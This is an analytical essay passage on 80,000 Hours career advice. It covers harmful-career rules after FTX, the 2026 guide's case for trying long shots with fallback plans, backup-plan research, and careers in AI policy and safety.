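80,000 Hours now uses two gambles to illustrate diminishing returns at a large scale. In its view, giving up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million is reasonable, but giving up $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously good. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first gamble has twice the expected value of the sure sum, while the second has the same expected value. Even a risk-neutral donor would have no reason to prefer the second gamble. A fairer comparison would offer a 20% chance of $20 billion. With logarithmic returns, that gamble would beat a certain $2 billion if other donors had more than about $5.7 billion.

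### Harmful careers and accidental harm

80,000 Hours first published its rule against harmful careers in June 2017, two years before Bankman-Fried founded FTX. The current version, in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, advises people to avoid careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. It also advises against actions within a job that seem very wrong by ordinary moral standards.

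80,000 Hours gives reasons to avoid harmful work that apply even to people who care only about consequences. Such work can damage a person's character and the reputation of everyone associated with them. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, particularly when they stand to gain money or status, and there is often a similar job that does less harm. Finally, the view that only consequences matter may be wrong. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards it.

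The rule has exceptions. Oskar Schindler, for example, ran munitions factories for the Nazis but used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers. As a rough guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that harm may be permissible when the benefits are 100 times larger than the harm, though some would accept 10 times and others would require more than 1,000. When the benefits exceed the harm but fall short of that threshold, it tells readers to ask whether they would be using the harm as a means to their end, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. FTX fails the first two tests because Bankman-Fried used customers' money without their consent.

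Someone could still use the threshold of 100 to justify theft if they believed that a dollar does 100 times as much good for a very poor person as for an FTX customer. 80,000 Hours tries to prevent this by requiring high confidence and by counting hidden harms, such as the damage to other people working for the same cause. It also recommends following simple moral rules instead of calculating case by case. This is the better safeguard, because someone who wants to go ahead can usually produce an estimate that meets the threshold.

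People can also do harm without breaking any moral rule. A failed novelist mostly wastes their own time, but in a small, new field one bad project can damage the reputation of all the others, take staff and money from better work, or discourage someone more capable from starting. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes how the organisation's early publicity for earning to give was so successful that many people still think this is its top recommendation, despite several corrections. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and well established and its results are often measurable. AI policy may be the riskiest area it recommends.

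Ambitious people face a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person in a group effectively decides for everyone. Suppose ten people could each launch a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If they all act on their own judgement, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to find out what others in their field think, and to hold back if most of them disagree.

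### Whether the advice was at fault

Bankman-Fried clearly broke the advice as Todd had written it. Under the 2021 procedure, readers were supposed to change or drop any path that might do serious harm to the world, and the rule against harmful careers was already four years old. Naik blamed effective altruist ideas for some of the risk-taking but did not think they encouraged dishonesty. If anything, he thought the movement emphasized integrity more than most groups do. On this view, the principle was sound, but 80,000 Hours picked a bad role model and should have made its warnings more prominent.

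The other view is that the advice made such a breach more likely. Someone who believes the tenth billion is nearly as valuable as the first has less reason to stop while they are ahead. Naik thought that without this belief, Bankman-Fried would probably have left after Alameda's early success and donated what he had made. This is hard to test because it depends on one man's motives, and many people heard the same arguments without defrauding anyone.

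The advice about risk was flawed whether or not it contributed to the fraud. If Bankman-Fried had lost only his own fortune in honest trades, FTX's customers would have kept their $8 billion, but charities that had hired staff because of his promises would still have lost their funding. The 2021 article did not prepare a very large donor for this responsibility to charities, and the podcast encouraged one to take more risk.

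Todd's procedure also relied on the person with the most to gain from a project to judge how much harm it might do. 80,000 Hours now tells people who aim high to set up safeguards, and in 2023 it supported stronger governance of important organisations. These safeguards can restrain a founder only if someone else can enforce them.

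## The 2026 career guide: long shots first, fallback plans and AI careers

Todd also wrote the career guide that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, online and as a book. He still tells readers to aim high, but his main reason is now that most people can return to safer work after a few years if a long shot fails. If it succeeds, they keep the benefit for decades. He therefore recommends trying the most promising long shot first. He uses the term "exploration value" for what a person can learn by trying a path. It is high when the path might be far better than the person's best guess, they are very unsure about it, and they can test it fairly quickly.

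### Two arms of a slot machine

Todd explains the idea with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays $2 on every pull. The other pays either $3 every time or nothing every time, with equal odds. A player who gets only one pull should take the $2, because the uncertain arm is worth $1.50 on average. With more pulls, the player can try the uncertain arm first, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to the $2 arm. The first pull then brings $1.50 on average and each later one $2.50. This strategy matches the safe arm over two pulls and beats it on average over three or more. Over ten pulls, it brings an average of $24 instead of $20.

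This works only because the uncertain arm is consistent. If it paid $3 or nothing at random on each pull, the player couldn't use the first result to predict the next and should stick with the $2. Policy work resembles the consistent arm, because someone who turns out to be good at it will probably still be good at it five years later. Early success in a startup may be due more to luck.

Todd calls the method the "upper confidence interval" algorithm, but its usual name is upper confidence bound. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average payoff so far, then picks the option with the highest total. In a common version, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls on that option. The bonus shrinks as the player tries an option more often. For careers, Todd gives no formula and tells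 readers to rank paths by how good they would be in the best 10% or so of scenarios, try the top one, and move down the list if it fails.

That is close to his 2021 procedure, but the option to return to a fallback fixes much of what was wrong with it. For example, a one-in-ten chance of doing 100 units of good has an expected value of 10, which is worse than a steady job that does 20. If people who fail can return to that job, the expected value rises to 28, minus any good lost by making the attempt.

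Changing careers can take years, and most people can make only a few attempts, whereas a gambler can switch slot machines freely and see the result at once. Some options are also lost, such as returning to academia after leaving it.

### AI policy or earning to give

Todd applies the argument to a choice between AI policy and a safe corporate job with earning to give. He supposes that policy work would do twice as much good if it went well, but has only a 25% chance of going well. If a year of earning to give does 1 unit of good, a permanent move into policy does 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units a year on average, so the corporate job is better. If the person can return to the corporate job after failing at policy, each year after the trial does 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 units on average. Todd concludes that the person should try policy first.

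How long it makes sense for them to try depends on their time horizon, the number of years over which they expect their work to matter. Suppose the trial itself does no good. With a horizon of T years and a trial of t years, policy first is better if 1.25(T − t) is more than T, so the trial must take less than a fifth of the horizon. That means less than six years out of 30, or less than one out of five.

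Earning to give must also still be worth returning to. It would have to keep at least two-thirds of its former value even if the trial took almost no time, and 81% after a three-year trial with a 30-year horizon. But Todd also says that moving from a corporate job to a nonprofit is usually easier than the reverse, so people unsure between the two should start with the corporate job. That advice contradicts his own example if the policy job is at a nonprofit. Someone whose old employer would take them back at close to their old salary can try policy first, but someone who would have to start again near the bottom should probably do the corporate job first.

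Todd adds that he does not mean careers that a person has only a 2% chance of landing. That makes sense for a path twice as good as the default, since a trial would be worthwhile only if it took at most seven months of a 30-year horizon. If the path were ten times as good, the trial could take up to four and a half years. *Career exploration*, an older 80,000 Hours article, says that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others. The better reason to avoid most 2% chances is that people can rarely tell in advance that a path is ten times as good.

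### Aiming high when time may be short

In its summary of the guide, 80,000 Hours tells readers to aim higher "especially if you have a longer time horizon". Todd suggests that people starting their careers choose the path that looks best in the top 5% of scenarios. As they get older, he suggests they consider the top 10% of scenarios, then the top 20%, and finally choose whatever they expect to be best.

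He illustrates this with someone who has a 50% chance of finding a career four times as good as their current one. He says the search is worth up to five years if they have ten left, and up to 15 if they have 30. These figures assume the person does no good after a failed search. If they can return to their old career, the limits rise to six and 18 years.

80,000 Hours also thinks the time left to influence AI may be short. Qureshi (2026), who hosts the organisation's podcast, wrote that the window "could be closing fast". When she interviewed Todd, he cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Combined with the advice about horizons, this seems to imply that the people most worried about AI should aim lowest.

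Todd gave part of the answer in the interview, which 80,000 Hours released in May 2026. He described three scenarios. In the first, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job that people do on a computer, follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, perhaps for decades. Todd thinks most people should not act as if the first is true, though some argue for doing so because the world would be least prepared and each person's work would matter most. A student may not have graduated by 2029, but might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years in government. People with established careers gain less from waiting, so they can concentrate on the first scenario.

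He makes the related point in 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* that even with only five years left, spending one of them on training pays off if it makes a person 30% more productive for the other four, since 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, which is more than five. He suggests working out the horizon in each scenario and taking an average. The table does this for the AI policy example, assuming horizons of five and 30 years are equally likely. It shows the gain from trying policy first, measured in years of earning to give.

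| Length of trial | Five-year horizon | 30-year horizon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0 | +6.25 | +3.1 |
| Three years | −2.5 | +3.75 | +0.6 |

If a year's work matters twice as much in the short scenario, the average for the three-year trial falls to −0.6, while the one-year trial still gains 3.1. So a short horizon is a reason to avoid long shots that take years to test, such as a PhD, but people can still aim high if they can quickly find out whether they are suited to the work.

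Todd gives examples of people who found out quickly. Daniel Ziegler, who could already code, studied machine learning intensively for six weeks and then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, joined a technology policy fellowship and within two years was working on congressional hearings about COVID-19 and virus research. Both are success stories, so they show that a fast move is possible but not how often it works.

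### Plans A, B and Z

Todd recommends that readers about to take a risk make an A/B/Z plan, an idea he took from *The Startup of You* by LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. Plan A is the route they most want, Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and Plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if both fail.

His main example in 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* is Megan Cansfield, who had studied in Michigan and Beijing and wanted to reduce the risks from AI and great-power conflict. Her Plan A was to work her way up in the US government and eventually advise on AI treaties. Her Plan B was a consulting firm focused on Asia, or another job in national security or the public sector. Her Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations. She became a social media analyst at the US embassy in Beijing, advised a US cybersecurity agency in 2024, and won a fellowship at the Centre for the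 Governance of AI, a think tank, in 2025.

Corporate investigations was a sensible Plan Z because the field tends to do well in recessions, when other jobs are scarce. A fallback is much less useful if it fails for the same reason as Plan A. Someone who leaves an office job to work on AI, for example, should ask whether AI could take over their old job while they are away.

As in 2021, Todd tells readers to picture the worst case and adjust their plan. The guide lists six serious risks: burnout, depression, a ruined reputation, broken commitments, significant harm to others and damage to one's own character. Todd advises people who still find the worst case unacceptable to build a safety net before trying Plan A.

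### Whether a fallback makes people try less hard

Todd argues that people take more risks when they know they will be all right. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (2016), Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman found a possible drawback. They ran four experiments in which people unscrambled sentences to win a small reward. Before starting, some participants had to think of another way to get something similar, such as free food elsewhere on campus.

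| Participants | Reward | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | A snack | 4.21 | 4.48 | −6% |
| 119 | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.67 | 7.23 | −8% |
| 368 | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.80 | 7.14 | −5% |
| 134 | $1 | 2.38 | 3.32 | −28% |

Tiredness does not seem to explain the result, because people who had brainstormed about something else did about as well as people who had not brainstormed at all. In the last experiment, participants with a backup plan also wanted the dollar less, which accounted for part of the gap. Shin and Milkman expect the effect only where success depends on effort, and they think an unattractive backup plan may do less harm.

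The experiments involved a few minutes of puzzles for a snack, so their results may not apply to careers. Even if the largest of these effects carried over in full, a fallback would still be worth having. In the AI policy example, a 28% cut would lower the chance of success from 25% to 18%. The average value of a year after the trial would fall from 1.25 to 1.18, compared with 0.5 for someone with no fallback.

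In *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, Napolitano and Freund ran a simulated negotiation with 204 people. They found that having a backup plan did no harm by itself, but people who thought theirs was very useful switched to it more readily and did worse. This suggests keeping Plan Z tolerable but a little dull, though a comfortable Plan B is probably the greater temptation.

Giving up too late is also a danger, especially for someone who plans to try several long shots in turn. Mlynski, Mueller and colleagues report in *A backup plan for life?* that alternative life paths make it easier for people to let go when they are torn about continuing. Todd recommends reviewing a plan every 6 to 24 months, or setting a test in advance, such as publishing a certain number of papers by a certain date.

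Another way to limit the risk is to keep the old job during the trial. *Should I Quit My Day Job?* (Raffiee and Feng, 2014) used a long-running American survey to follow 1,093 people who were self-employed full-time at some point between 1994 and 2008. Those who started their business while still employed were a third less likely to give it up at any given time than those who went straight from a job into full-time self-employment. In a larger sample of employees, risk-averse people were less likely than others to quit their jobs to start a business, but about as likely to start one on the side.

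These people chose to keep their jobs, and those whose side business went badly could drop it before being counted in the comparison. So the figure does not mean that keeping a job makes a given idea a third safer. Still, weeding out bad ideas early is useful to someone deciding whether to quit. Most of the businesses were also very different from venture-backed startups, and survival is a poor measure of success for a long shot.

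Part-time trials also do well in Todd's example. If someone can keep doing half as much good as before while they test policy work, they can spend up to a third of their horizon on the test instead of a fifth.

### Applying for work in AI safety

80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. It counts hundreds of positions that could help, many of them non-technical. Applicants also need to know how many people compete for each place, and can ask each programme for its latest acceptance rate. If each application has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 applications give a 64% chance of at least one offer. If each has a 2% chance, that falls to 33%. The real chance is usually lower, because employers look for similar things,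 so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next.

Someone who resigns before looking for a new job also gives up their salary, so it is usually better to apply before quitting. Rejected applicants' fallback options depend on their previous work. Ziegler could have taken an ordinary programming job, and Polk could presumably have gone back to nursing. Todd said in the interview that many organisations are short of people in operations and communications, and those skills are also in demand outside AI safety.

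For a technical researcher, an obvious alternative is a job at a company building the most advanced AI, but people who worry about AI disagree about whether such jobs do more good than harm. Supporters argue that safety researchers need access to the strongest models and that employees can influence a company's decisions. Critics answer that staff who joined out of concern for safety have helped speed up a dangerous race, and that high pay makes it hard to leave or even to see the problem. Both sides could cite the research on training models with human feedback that Ziegler contributed to at OpenAI, because it made models better at doing what people want and therefore easier to sell.

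The disagreement is mostly about whether the company would move just as fast without the person, and whether it would act on their safety work. 80,000 Hours' rule against harmful careers cannot settle this, because it applies only once someone has decided that the job does serious harm.

It also exposes a gap in the slot machine argument. The player sees what each arm pays, but an employee at an AI company mainly sees promotions and a rising salary, which would look the same even if the work were making the world more dangerous. "If it works out, keep going" is safe advice only for people who can judge the good they do separately from their career success. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* warned readers to limit the downside first. Todd's 2026 chapter on exploration omits this warning, though he covers harm elsewhere in the guide.

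### The 2026 debate about ambition

In February 2026 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, urged people who want to do good to aim higher and work much harder, above all on AI. He cited Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and US president Lyndon Johnson as examples of extreme effort, though he disapproved of much of their behaviour. He thought most ambitious people work on unimportant problems. He also warned about burnout and said that many founders ruin their marriages and fail anyway.

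One critic thought that he and 80,000 Hours overstated the gains. Someone earning $150,000 is unlikely to reach $600,000 by working longer hours or negotiating harder, and has a better chance if they choose the right specialism. Even a 5% chance of quadrupling one's donations would justify nearly four years without donating, out of 30, if the old salary were still available afterwards. But the argument for long shots depends on being able to return to one's earlier position, and parents can't recover years of missed time with their children.

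Another critic argued that good judgment and cooperation are scarcer than hard work, and that stories about ruthless individuals could mislead young readers. Judgment matters more when people are less sure that a project is good. A project with a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected value of 0.1. Working twice as hard raises that to 0.2, while choosing a project with a 65% chance of doing good raises it to 0.3. For a project that is almost certainly beneficial, such as distributing a proven vaccine, working harder makes more difference than better judgment.

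The adviser largely agreed and said he wanted people to combine ambition with judgment and cooperation. He defended his choice of examples by saying that an essay about admirable but obscure people would have attracted far less interest. That may be true, but promoting Bankman-Fried as a striking success story had already done 80,000 Hours serious harm.

People can also raise their aims in small steps. One commenter proposed working hard towards a goal for three months, then spending a week looking for flaws in the plan before setting the next goal. Todd similarly tells readers without a long-term vision to look for a next step that teaches them something and builds some career capital. Working in small steps suits government, where Cansfield could move from one post to a more influential one. It is harder for someone starting a company that needs full-time staff and outside money from the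 beginning.
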